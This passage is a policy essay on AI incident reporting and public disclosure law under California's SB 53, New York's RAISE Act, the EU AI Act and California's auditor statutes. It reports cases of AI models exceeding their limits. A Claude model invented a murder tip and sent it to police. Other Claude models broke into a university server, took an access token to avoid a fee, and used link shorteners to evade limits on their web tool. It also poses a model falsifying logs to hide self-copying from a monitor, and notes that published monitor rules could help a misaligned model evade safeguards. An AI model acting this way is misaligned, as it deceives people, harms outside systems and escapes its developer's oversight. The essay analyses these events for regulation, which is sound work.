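| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for frontier models, voluntary for others |
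| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What happens afterwards | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Review by Cal OES, which may pass reports to other parts of government |

Wei and Heim call a flaw in a system a "hazard". A "situation" arises when the system is in surroundings where the flaw matters. Any event that follows is either a near miss or a harm event. If a law requires reports only of harm events, the information arrives only after harm has occurred.

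The first choice, between accountability and learning, constrains most of the others. Companies will hesitate to volunteer their mistakes to an agency that can fine them, so a system built for accountability tends to collect less of the information engineers need to learn from incidents. Wei and Heim found that systems with both goals are rare, and suggest running two separate ones. SB 53 moved somewhat in this direction during drafting. Under an earlier version, described in an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, companies would have reported to the Attorney General, who brings the enforcement lawsuits. The final law sends reports to an emergency-management agency instead, though that agency can share them.

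Who can report incidents determines how much information a reporting system can collect. Wei and Heim cite a study of a hospital emergency department in which staff reports identified the most incidents, but patients, families and the hospital's risk managers also helped identify them. American farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison control centres all send information about pesticides to a network of state, federal and international bodies. Knowledge of AI failures may be just as scattered. Both developers and members of the public can file reports through Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, but the agency has to review only those from developers and may ignore the rest.

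### Legal triggers and deadlines

When Wei and Heim surveyed the field in July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI. California and New York have since added their own rules. The EU has two sets of rules, in its Code of Practice and in Article 73 of the AI Act. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, meaning AI used for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring or policing, or built into products such as medical devices.

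| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Cal OES; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | A critical safety incident, in nearly the same sense | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that one occurred; 24 hours for imminent danger | New York's Department of Financial Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority | 1 January 2027 |
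| EU Code of Practice | A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | August 2025, under the Act's duties for such models |
| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 for other cases | The market surveillance authority of the country where it happened | In effect, 2 December 2027 for most listed uses; 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |

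The date in the last row was originally August 2026, when Article 73 was due to take effect. The EU's "digital omnibus" amendments postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and Article 73 has little practical effect until those rules apply.

Both European rules define a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This is much broader than California's definition, since a single death or unlawful discrimination can be enough, but it still requires harm. The Code adds serious breaches of a model's security, including the theft of its weights. It also requires follow-up reports at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of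 its resolution.

All four periods start when the developer learns of the event or has good reason to believe it happened, rather than when it occurs. This is fair to a company that could not have known, but a company with poor monitoring will discover fewer incidents and so have fewer to report.

### What SB 53 counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

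1. Someone gets into a model's weights, alters them or steals them without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
3. A "loss of control" of a frontier model kills or injures someone.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and only if it shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk".

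The references to death or bodily injury matter because late amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that actually result in harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this narrowing among the changes that answered opponents' concerns. The journalist Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

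Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of a company's best model, and the company discovers the theft the next day, when nobody has been hurt. SB 53 does not require the company to report the theft, even though it can't undo it. The theft becomes reportable if someone later dies as a result, but a warning is much less useful by then. Under the EU's Code, the company would have five days to report the theft.

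Most malfunctions also fall outside the duty, even when they kill someone. If a chatbot gives wrong advice about a medicine and a patient dies, the event is not a catastrophe in the legal sense, nobody has stolen the weights, and the model has not deceived its developer. The bill does not define "loss of control", and the ordinary meaning of that phrase is too narrow to cover bad advice.

Unforeseen behaviour and near misses can qualify only under the fourth kind, which requires no injury. Suppose a company uses a model in-house to write software, and the model falsifies its activity logs to hide from a monitor that it is copying itself to another server. An engineer catches it in time. The company would probably have to report this, as long as it accepts that the event shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. If the same model openly ignored an instruction and deleted a customer's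 data, the company would not have to report this, because the model deceived nobody.

The injury requirement also weakens the 24-hour rule, which covers critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An event of the first or third kind becomes a critical safety incident only after somebody has died or been injured, so a report made within 24 hours can warn only of further casualties.

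### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had instructed it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

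The model came to a page about a killing that included a form for tips. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, and asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant. The page contained no description of the killer, and the model left the name and contact fields blank, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police later found the message in the website's records. It had been marked as spam and never reached them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

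In Wei and Heim's terms, the hazard was a set of instructions that did not cover forms. It became a situation when Anthropic ran the model on live websites, and a near miss when the model pressed "submit". It would have been a harm event if the tip had reached a detective who spent a week on it or visited the victim's family.

#### Was it reportable?

The tip does not qualify as an incident under SB 53. It did not involve stolen weights, cause a catastrophe or injure anyone. The model did deceive the police, but the fourth kind of incident covers only deception of the developer. This is true whether or not Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, is large enough to count as a frontier model.

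The answer is the same under the other rules, for slightly different reasons. The table also shows when a report would have been due under each rule if the rule had applied and the tip had qualified, counting from 28 September, the day Anthropic discovered the tip.

| Rule | Did the tip qualify? | Report due if it had |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No: no death, injury or catastrophe, and no deception of the developer | 13 October, to Cal OES |
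| RAISE Act | No, for the same reasons; not yet in force | 1 October, to the Department of Financial Services |
| EU Code of Practice | No: no serious harm | 13 October, to the AI Office |
| AI Act, Article 73 | No: no serious harm, and not yet in effect | 13 October, to a national authority |

San José's template comes closest to covering the event. It counts "near harm" as an incident, but only if whatever prevented the harm was independent of the AI system and nobody had put it in place for that purpose. A spam filter on a tip line is independent of Claude, but stopping worthless tips is arguably its purpose, so the event might not count as near harm. The team could still call it an incident, because the template accepts minor inconvenience as harm and the police had to spend time tracing the message. The larger obstacle is that the template applies only to AI that the agency itself uses.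 If Philadelphia had adopted it, the city's plan would have covered its own chatbots but not someone else's model filling in its forms.

#### The two-month delay

Anthropic told the police, the White House and eventually the public, although none of the four rules required it to. The police say they were told on 7 October. A note in Anthropic's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny, gives the date as 8 October, "as soon as our technical review was complete". The department called "the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

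By the police's dates, the delay was longer, at 81 days. For the first 72, Anthropic did not know what its model had done. It then took nine days to tell the police, which is within SB 53's 15-day limit but would have missed New York's 72-hour one. A shorter reporting deadline would have done little for Philadelphia, because it could have cut the delay by at most nine days. A rule that someone must review what test models do on live websites within, say, two days could have saved most of the time.

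Waiting for a nine-day review before telling the police is also hard to justify. They only needed to know that the tip was false, not why the model had invented a witness. This supports using a two-step notice like San José's. The spam filter had already caught the tip, but Anthropic had no part in that.

#### The rest of Anthropic's October report

The tip was one of several events described in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026. The company sorted them into four categories: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on the model's web tool. It judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were less serious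 than the security incidents it had reported in July and September.

Some of them went further than the tip did. In one, Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a scientific tool hosted by a university. It found a script on the university's server that returned any file, used it to read the script's code, found a flaw and ran commands on the server. In another, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the fee.

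The link-shortening cases may be the closest to SB 53's fourth kind of incident, because the model was evading a limit set by its own developer. Anthropic would still have had to report them only if the method was deceptive and showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and its assessment of the cases suggests it would say they did not meet both conditions. If the company did file a report, the public has no right to see it.

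Anthropic attributes most of these behaviours to "persistence", a tendency to work around an obstacle instead of stopping. Persistence does not explain the Philadelphia tip very well, since nothing was blocking the model. Anthropic itself thinks Claude was only producing example content for its task, without trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. The difference affects how to correct the behaviour. Training a model to give up sooner might have prevented the university intrusion, but such a model could still fill in a police form if nobody has told it not to.

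The measures Anthropic announced cover both problems. It switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Bot Mutiny reports that new tooling blocked all the described cases when the company tested it on them. That is a good check on the repair, but it doesn't show how the tooling would handle a new kind of failure. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight organisation, welcomed the voluntary disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification.

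### Proposals to widen the duty

In 2025, experts convened by The Future Society discussed how broadly to define an incident. A definition limited to proven damage misses early warnings, while one that includes every concern gives officials more reports than they can handle. The summary of their discussion, which does not claim to record a consensus, recommends a broad definition with duties that grow with severity. Reports would be mandatory for severe incidents, and near misses could be reported through voluntary channels.

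Developers and the state have both since called for stronger rules. In August 2026, a month after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI argued that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Industry objections had helped narrow the law a year earlier.

California published recommendations on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared the recommendations with four outside experts and consulted Cal OES. The recommendations would expand incident reporting and require companies to have verified procedures for shutting down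 their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It would also set baseline standards, which companies now set themselves, and independent testers would check models during training, development and use. Most of these changes would need new legislation.

An expanded reporting duty would cover the Philadelphia tip only if it dropped the requirement of injury and included harm to outsiders as well as deception of the developer. Any unauthorised action by a model on someone else's system could trigger the duty. The developer could have 72 hours to tell the system's owner, and could send the state a monthly list of minor cases so that officials did not have to open a file on each. "Unauthorised" would have to mean without the website owner's agreement, regardless of what the developer had allowed, because Anthropic's instructions had not forbidden Claude to submit a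 form.

Legislators would also have to deal with late discovery. They could require developers to monitor any model that has access to outside systems, or start the reporting period on the day a reasonably careful company would have noticed the event. The second option is harder to apply, since a court would have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a field where companies are still building the tools. A monitoring requirement is easier to check, and it would have addressed the 72 days when nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip.

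## The arguments for making the documents public

The Philadelphia police and the public learned about the false tip because Anthropic decided to tell them. Supporters of compulsory disclosure don't want to leave such decisions to the company, and they give five main reasons. For several of these, a confidential report to a regulator might be enough. The two main reasons to publish are that outsiders can hold a company to a promise they have read, and that people should know about serious risks they did not choose.

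### Developers know the most about their systems

1. A developer knows more than anyone else about what its model can do and how it has failed.
2. Customers, users and legislators need some of that knowledge to protect themselves or to write good laws.
3. Developers do not reliably share it unless a law makes them.
4. Therefore the law should require disclosure.

Bommasani and colleagues make this argument in their 2025 report for California, drawing on the history of the tobacco and oil industries. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but they publicly stressed that the science was uncertain. In 1980 the American Petroleum Institute published a booklet that played down climate change, six months after an engineer had warned its task force that warming could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Bommasani and colleagues add that they do not assume AI companies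 have the same motives.

The tobacco case supports the argument only indirectly, because independent studies linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s and the public did not depend on the manufacturers for that fact. Disclosing the manufacturers' files would have added their own admission of the link, making it much harder to present the question as unsettled. AI developers have a larger advantage over outsiders than tobacco manufacturers did, because outsiders cannot test a model that a company has not released.

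California's legislature agreed that voluntary disclosure was inadequate, finding that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

Legislators could learn much of what they need from confidential reports or an agency's summary of them, but customers could not. A large hospital chain might refuse to buy a model unless the developer shared its test results, but a small clinic lacks that bargaining power. This argument therefore supports publishing the information customers need, but does not settle who should see the rest.

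Developers can disclose only what they know, which is a serious difficulty that Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge. Anthropic did not know about the tip for 72 days, and no disclosure law could have made the company share it during that time. One reply is that a good document also exposes gaps in the developer's knowledge. If a company lists its tests and none of them involves live websites, a reader can ask why. Bommasani and colleagues' own answer is to have outsiders test the models too.

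### Outsiders can enforce a published promise

1. Competition gives a company reasons to drop safety commitments that cost it time or money.
2. Courts, customers and journalists can punish a broken promise only if they know what the company promised.
3. A company that expects punishment is more likely to keep its word.
4. Therefore companies should publish their commitments.

Senator Scott Wiener's office made a similar argument for SB 53 in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025). The bill would turn companies' existing voluntary promises into legal duties, so that companies that kept them would not lose out to those that did not.

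In its 2025 comments on a draft of the California report, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties organisation, explained why voluntary promises tend to weaken. A more capable model can earn more money, so each week of delay costs more, and it may also have more dangerous abilities, which are embarrassing to disclose. CDT cited a news report that Google had broken a 2023 commitment to publish reports on all its significant new public models. It also argued that developers would be more reluctant to skip an important test if they had to admit it publicly.

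Of the three kinds of punishment, only the one in court could work without publication, and it would work less well. A court could enforce a promise that the public has never seen if the company had filed it with the state, but somebody would still have to notice the breach. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, expects SB 53's enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. A journalist could not recognise a breach of a confidential policy, though an employee might. Customers also cannot choose the company with the better policy if they have read neither.

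ARI mainly objects that the company writes its own commitments and can withdraw them. Under SB 53, a developer can drop a commitment by publishing an updated policy, even if the change makes the public less safe. The usual reply is that the company has to do this publicly, because it must publish both the new version and a justification.

The reply is only partly convincing, because the law gives the company 30 days to publish changes to its framework. A company that had promised outside testing for every major model, and found that the tester needed another three weeks, could amend its framework on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and explain the amendment a month later. The transparency report due on release day would have to state how far outside evaluators took part, so an attentive reader might notice that something was missing, but the model would already be on the market. Legislators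 could close this gap by requiring companies to publish any weakening of a framework before it takes effect.

### Outside experts find errors that insiders miss

1. A developer's tests can be wrong even when everyone involved is honest.
2. A small regulator will not catch all the mistakes.
3. Outside experts are more numerous and have more varied knowledge.
4. Therefore developers should publish enough detail for outsiders to check their tests.

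CDT cites the case of OpenAI's o3-mini. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the model on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and got a substantially different result from OpenAI's. The discrepancy came to light because Epoch could run the test itself, so the case is better evidence for giving researchers access to models than for publishing documents about them.

Readers can spot other errors from the documents alone. If a company tested only 12 novices and concluded that its model gave novices no useful help with biology, a reader could object that the sample was too small without having access to the model. The reader couldn't do this if the company disclosed only that the risk was "low". CDT considers such labels of limited value on their own and recommends publishing enough scientific detail for independent experts to replicate an assessment, but SB 53 requires only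 summaries.

Non-experts would benefit indirectly from publication. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) rates the law's transparency as "partial" because it produces a large volume of disclosure without any check that readers understand it. Researchers and journalists can explain technical documents to those readers, but they need access to the documents to do so.

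A panel of experts sworn to secrecy could find many of the same errors as public reviewers, and for tests involving weapons it may be the safest arrangement. Bommasani and colleagues attribute three advantages to outside evaluators: there are thousands of them, they come from more varied backgrounds than a developer's staff, and they have no commercial ties to the developer. A panel could keep its independence if the company did not choose the members, but it would be much smaller and less varied, so it could miss problems that someone outside it would have spotted.

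One objection to publication is that documents are of little use to researchers who are not allowed to test the model. Companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, and researchers who break them risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a "safe harbor", a guarantee that companies would not punish good-faith testing. Bommasani and colleagues support the idea, so their reply to the objection is that companies should both publish documents and allow outside testing. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers but does not include a safe harbor for outside researchers.

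### Developers can learn from one another's failures

1. Models from different developers often fail in the same ways.
2. A developer that hears of a failure elsewhere can prevent the same failure in its own systems.
3. A company gains little by warning its competitors.
4. Therefore developers should have to report failures in a form that others can use.

McGregor gave this reason for founding the AI Incident Database. Bommasani and colleagues add technical support for the first premise. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, often works on several companies' models. If an image generator readily produces illegal pictures, the fault may lie in training data that other developers also used.

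Of these arguments, this one depends least on publication, because findings can be shared while the reports stay confidential. In American aviation, NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, the industry's regulator. Bommasani and colleagues suggest a similar system for AI, in which an agency would keep the reports secret and could pass anonymised findings to other developers.

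SB 53 keeps the reports secret but does little to pass on their lessons. Cal OES may send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the list does not include other developers. An incident that officials reviewed just after one yearly summary would have to wait almost a year for the next. Even then, an anonymised total such as "three incidents of deception" would not help an engineer prevent another. A prompt, detailed and confidential notice to other developers would pass on the lessons better than a public report with the technical detail removed.

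Companies might not report their failures. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance even where reporting is mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. They reply that reporting works better when everyone involved wants to solve the problem, or when those who report have some protection from punishment.

It is plausible that companies would report a jailbreak that criminals are using against every developer. It is less plausible that a company would report that a model had deceived it, since it would be admitting a weakness that its rivals might not share. Publication could make companies even less willing to report, which is one of the main arguments for confidentiality.

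### People exposed to a risk should know about it

1. People are entitled to know about a serious risk that others impose on them without their consent.
2. The most capable AI systems may impose such risks even on people who never use them.
3. Therefore those people are entitled to know how serious the risks are and what the developers are doing about them.

A driver can fasten a seat belt and a smoker can quit, but Bommasani and colleagues argue that an individual cannot meaningfully opt out of AI's effects on society. They do not claim that this gives people a right to information. The California legislature came closer when it cited the need to "alert policymakers and the public to serious risks and harms" as one of its reasons for SB 53. American law has recognised a similar right for people living near chemical plants since 1986.

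A confidential report cannot satisfy this argument, because it would not reach the people entitled to the information. When only a few people are at risk and the company knows who they are, it can tell them directly, as Anthropic told the police. But nobody knows in advance whom a cyberattack or an engineered disease would harm, so the only way to inform those people is to inform everyone. The public does not need every detail. Someone who lives beside a chemical plant needs to know what could leak and how the operator would respond, but has no obvious claim to the plant's blueprints.

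#### Seeing a system and having power over it

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) is a well-known criticism of the belief that people who can see inside a system can also govern it. Ananny and Crawford argue that transparency can be disconnected from power. If the people in charge can ignore what the public has learned, disclosure changes nothing and may leave the public more cynical.

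This is a particular problem for the argument from consent. People have a claim to the information because they cannot avoid the risk, but that also makes the information less useful to them. A Californian who reads that a model has come close to a dangerous threshold cannot opt out of the risk, as a smoker who reads a warning can by quitting, and has no vote on whether the company releases the next model.

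One reply is that people are entitled to the information even if they have no use for it. A doctor, for example, should normally tell patients about an incurable illness if they want to know. Another reply is that people who are powerless alone may be able to act together, through elections, lawsuits and campaigns. Bommasani and colleagues make this second reply to the charge of "transparency washing", meaning disclosure that takes the place of real change. They think public disclosure is more likely to lead to accountability because governments, journalists, campaigners and academics can all use it. They also recommend a concrete plan for analysing the information and basing decisions on it.

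CDT takes the danger more seriously. Token disclosures require almost nothing of a company, and a campaign for vague transparency can use up political support that a more careful proposal would need. CDT therefore wants to tie each disclosure requirement to a specific regulatory purpose.

SB 53 partly meets that test, for example by requiring developers to follow their published frameworks. But ARI points out that if a developer found a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on the market, the law itself would not require the company to reduce it. Unless the company had committed to act in its framework, the public could only press for a new law or hope that an existing one applied. Ananny and Crawford's criticism is strongest in that situation.

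### Trust but verify

All five arguments depend on companies' disclosures being true. Bommasani and colleagues propose "trust but verify", meaning that developers should publish what they find and somebody independent should check it. Developers understand the technology better than the state does, so the state should draw on their expertise. But developers also make money from it, and tobacco and oil companies misled the public for decades when they had a similar incentive.

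Verification is also supposed to improve competition. If customers can compare companies' safety practices and trust the comparison, careful companies gain an advantage and the others have a reason to catch up. Publishing claims that nobody checks could have the opposite effect, because customers couldn't tell exaggerated claims from accurate ones.

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting this approach into practice. The guide starts from an "evidence dilemma". If legislators act before they understand a risk, they may entrench rules that do not work, but if they wait for proof, society may be unprepared. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025)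 had already described the law's transparency measures as "evidence-generating" a few weeks after the governor signed it.

Even a weak disclosure law could be worth having if it shows legislators what a stronger one should contain. This benefit depends on legislators returning to the subject, as California's have done.

The Carnegie report should not count as independent support for the California report. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the California report and belonged to the writing group for the Carnegie one. Carnegie discloses that Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic and that another of the writers now works at Cal OES.

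#### How much does SB 53 verify?

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that the approach behind SB 53 "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims", but ARI complains that the law provides no systematic way to check whether companies are keeping their commitments. The text of the law supports ARI, since it doesn't require Cal OES or the Attorney General to test a model, inspect a company or compare a published framework with what the company's staff do. Stanford Law School also notes that the law creates no dedicated regulator.

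Singer, Ziosi and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". Verification would not address ARI's other complaint, that the law sets no minimum standard. An auditor could only check whether a company did what it promised, even if it had promised to do almost nothing about catastrophic risk.

### California's laws on verifiers and auditors

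On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws intended to build up the missing profession of AI auditing. SB 813 provides for "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. The table follows the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

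| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Main deadline | The Government Operations Agency publishes its criteria by 1 January 2028 | The agency opens the register by 1 January 2029 |
| Who must take part | Nobody: auditors apply if they wish, and developers need not hire them | Anyone who sells or conducts the audits the law covers, from 2029 |
| Independence | The audited company may pay a market rate, but the fee may not depend on the result | No interest or relationship likely to impair objectivity, and no job-seeking with the company during the audit |
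| What the auditor reports, and to whom | Its methods, funding and governance, yearly, to the agency and the legislature | The audit, to the company it audited |
| If the auditor misbehaves | The agency may suspend or end its designation | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General |

The laws address a weakness of mandatory audits, which achieve little if anyone can call themselves an AI auditor. A company seeking a good result could choose the least demanding auditor. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reported that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. The register will let the public report an auditor's misconduct, and AB 1405 forbids auditors to retaliate against whistleblowers among their employees.

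The laws only partly answer ARI's complaint, though. SB 813 states that it does not require developers to undergo an audit, and Senator Jerry McNerney's office calls its framework voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The law gives companies one modest incentive to take part. If someone sues a company over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is relevant but does not settle the case.

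Both laws also became weaker before they reached the governor. The version of SB 813 that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July would have created a state commission to write minimum compliance standards and more demanding safety standards. The final version gives an existing agency a narrower task. An earlier draft of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The digest of the enacted law mentions a ban only during the audit, so an auditor could start work at the company soon afterwards.

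The word "independent" has also come to mean less than it did. Bommasani and colleagues distinguish a contractor who works for the developer from a true third party, which has no commercial or contractual ties to it. SB 813 lets the developer pay the organisation that assesses it. Companies also pay the auditors of their accounts, but an auditor that hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient even if the fee is fixed. A state agency could remove much of that pressure by choosing the auditor and charging the developer for the audit.

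Illinois's compulsory audits come closer to what ARI wanted. According to MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois law as well as the two Californian ones. The two states' approaches could work together, because SB 813 requires the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards and, where practicable, to accept audits that companies commissioned under similar rules elsewhere. A developer could then hire a California-recognised organisation to carry out its Illinois audit.

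The public would see the audit's outcome only because Illinois requires the developer to post it. California's two laws let the audited company keep the findings private. A private audit may well catch errors and prompt the company to correct them, which would provide much of the benefit claimed for outside expertise. But customers would not learn which company keeps its promises, and other people would not learn how much risk they face.

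## The arguments against, and rules on who sees what

California's audit laws let a company keep an auditor's findings to itself, and there are reasonable arguments for some secrecy of this kind. Worries about trade secrets, security and lawsuits mostly concern who reads a report, so keeping it confidential can partly address them. Complaints about vague promises, cost and free speech apply to almost any legal duty to write things down, whoever reads the result.

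### Trade secrets

A company that spends a year finding a better way to train models loses its lead if competitors can read about the method in a safety report. It also loses legal protection, because American law protects a trade secret only while the information is not generally known. Such leaks are likely in safety documents, since explaining why a model is dangerous can require explaining how the company built it.

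Publication could also make AI more dangerous. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that reveals it has moved much of its computing power to internal research. Rivals learn its strategy and may feel they have to do the same, which would speed up a race that safety rules are supposed to slow.

One reply is that much of what readers need has little commercial value. A rival learns almost nothing about training methods from whether a company tested its model on 12 novices or 200. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests that an incident report could describe the hazardous use of a model and leave out its architecture, training methods, computing power and data. Delaying public disclosure also helps. A company could tell regulators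 immediately how an internal model relates to its public ones, and tell everyone else a little later.

Some information is both commercially valuable and important for safety. For example, the techniques that make a model follow instructions reduce risk and also improve the product. Kolt and colleagues do not offer a precise rule for who should see such information. In practice the company usually decides, and it has an interest in defining trade secrets broadly.

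### Details that help attackers

If a company publishes the rules its monitor uses to spot requests about nerve agents, an attacker learns how to phrase a request that the monitor will miss, and even one such detail may be enough. Charnock and colleagues point out that a misaligned model, one pursuing goals its developer did not intend, could use the same information to evade its safeguards.

One answer to the objection that disclosure exposes weaknesses is to separate alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch particular violations. A general account of how a company trains a model to behave well reveals few weaknesses, so the company can publish it. The company can share the design of a particular monitor with trusted evaluators through a secure channel.

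If a company keeps its safeguards secret from everyone outside it, no outsider can find their weaknesses. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic could give him the access he needed without first describing the systems to the public.

Cryptographers have traditionally favored more disclosure. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Publishing the design lets many people look for flaws, and users can replace a leaked key. Most AI monitors have no equivalent of a key. Once attackers understand how a monitor works, the developer may have to redesign it, so the principle is a better argument for outside testing than for full publication.

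#### Announcing a weakness without the method

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reported that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the United States government before publishing it. The statement did not name the algorithms or explain the methods, but it said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their move to those standards to the first half of 2027.

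A bank's security staff could act on this by planning an earlier move of their own. The method would have helped them much less than it would have helped a thief. Ordinary readers could not check the claim, but Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid after a briefing from the Americans, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

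Withholding the names of the algorithms left people guessing which systems were weak, and Bitcoin's price fell sharply, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). This kind of secrecy also needs an end date. Google's Project Zero, which looks for software flaws, normally gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Replacing cryptography across the internet takes far longer, but a company can still commit to reviewing its decision at fixed intervals.

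### Fear of lawsuits

Suppose an engineer writes in a test report that a chatbot "sometimes encourages self-harm" in long conversations. If a user later dies, the family's lawyers will quote that sentence as proof that the company knew. A cautious legal department might tell staff to discuss such results by phone or describe them more mildly. It might even discourage testing, since a company cannot be made to disclose results it does not have.

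Kolt and colleagues accept that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Charnock and colleagues raise the same concern about reviews of a company's internal governance. This objection is more serious than the loss of a trade secret, because the company and the public would both know less.

Keeping risk assessments private only partly removes a company's reason to put less in writing, because in an American lawsuit the plaintiff's lawyers can usually demand relevant internal documents whether or not the company has published them. Publication does make a lawsuit more likely, by telling people that there is something to sue over.

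Lawmakers can penalise developers for not testing their models. SB 53 does this to some extent, because a large developer must describe its testing in its framework and then follow the framework. Lawmakers can also offer a safe harbour. Kolt and colleagues propose protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system, and cite precedents in environmental and financial regulation. This protection should cover only the act of reporting, or a company could escape responsibility for an injury by reporting it first.

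SB 53's exception for statements made in good faith is much narrower and does not stop an injured person from suing. Researchers have studied other industries to see whether companies look less hard for problems when they face disclosure rules.

### Vaguer promises

SB 53 made large developers' frameworks binding, which can put the more careful companies at a disadvantage. For example, one company might promise 20 days of outside testing for each major model, while another says only that it "may" consult outsiders. If the testers fall ill on day 18 and the first company releases its model anyway, it has broken its promise, while the second could skip outside testing altogether without violating its framework. The first company has taken on more legal risk, and its lawyers will probably recommend the second company's wording at the next annual review.

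Keeping promises confidential would not make them less vague, because a company has the same reason to be vague in a binding promise that only a regulator reads. Lawmakers could remove the penalty for breaking promises, but then nobody could enforce them. It would be better for the law to specify how precise each promise must be, as New York may have done by requiring frameworks to describe each subject "in detail". Companies could still publish more ambitious goals, marked as non-binding, in addition to the required commitments.

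A related problem arises when companies can read each other's documents. Charnock and colleagues warn of "marginal risk arguments", in which a developer points to a competitor's weaker practices as a reason not to improve its own. Publication can therefore lower standards as well as raise them, though a legal minimum would limit how far they could fall.

### Cost to smaller firms

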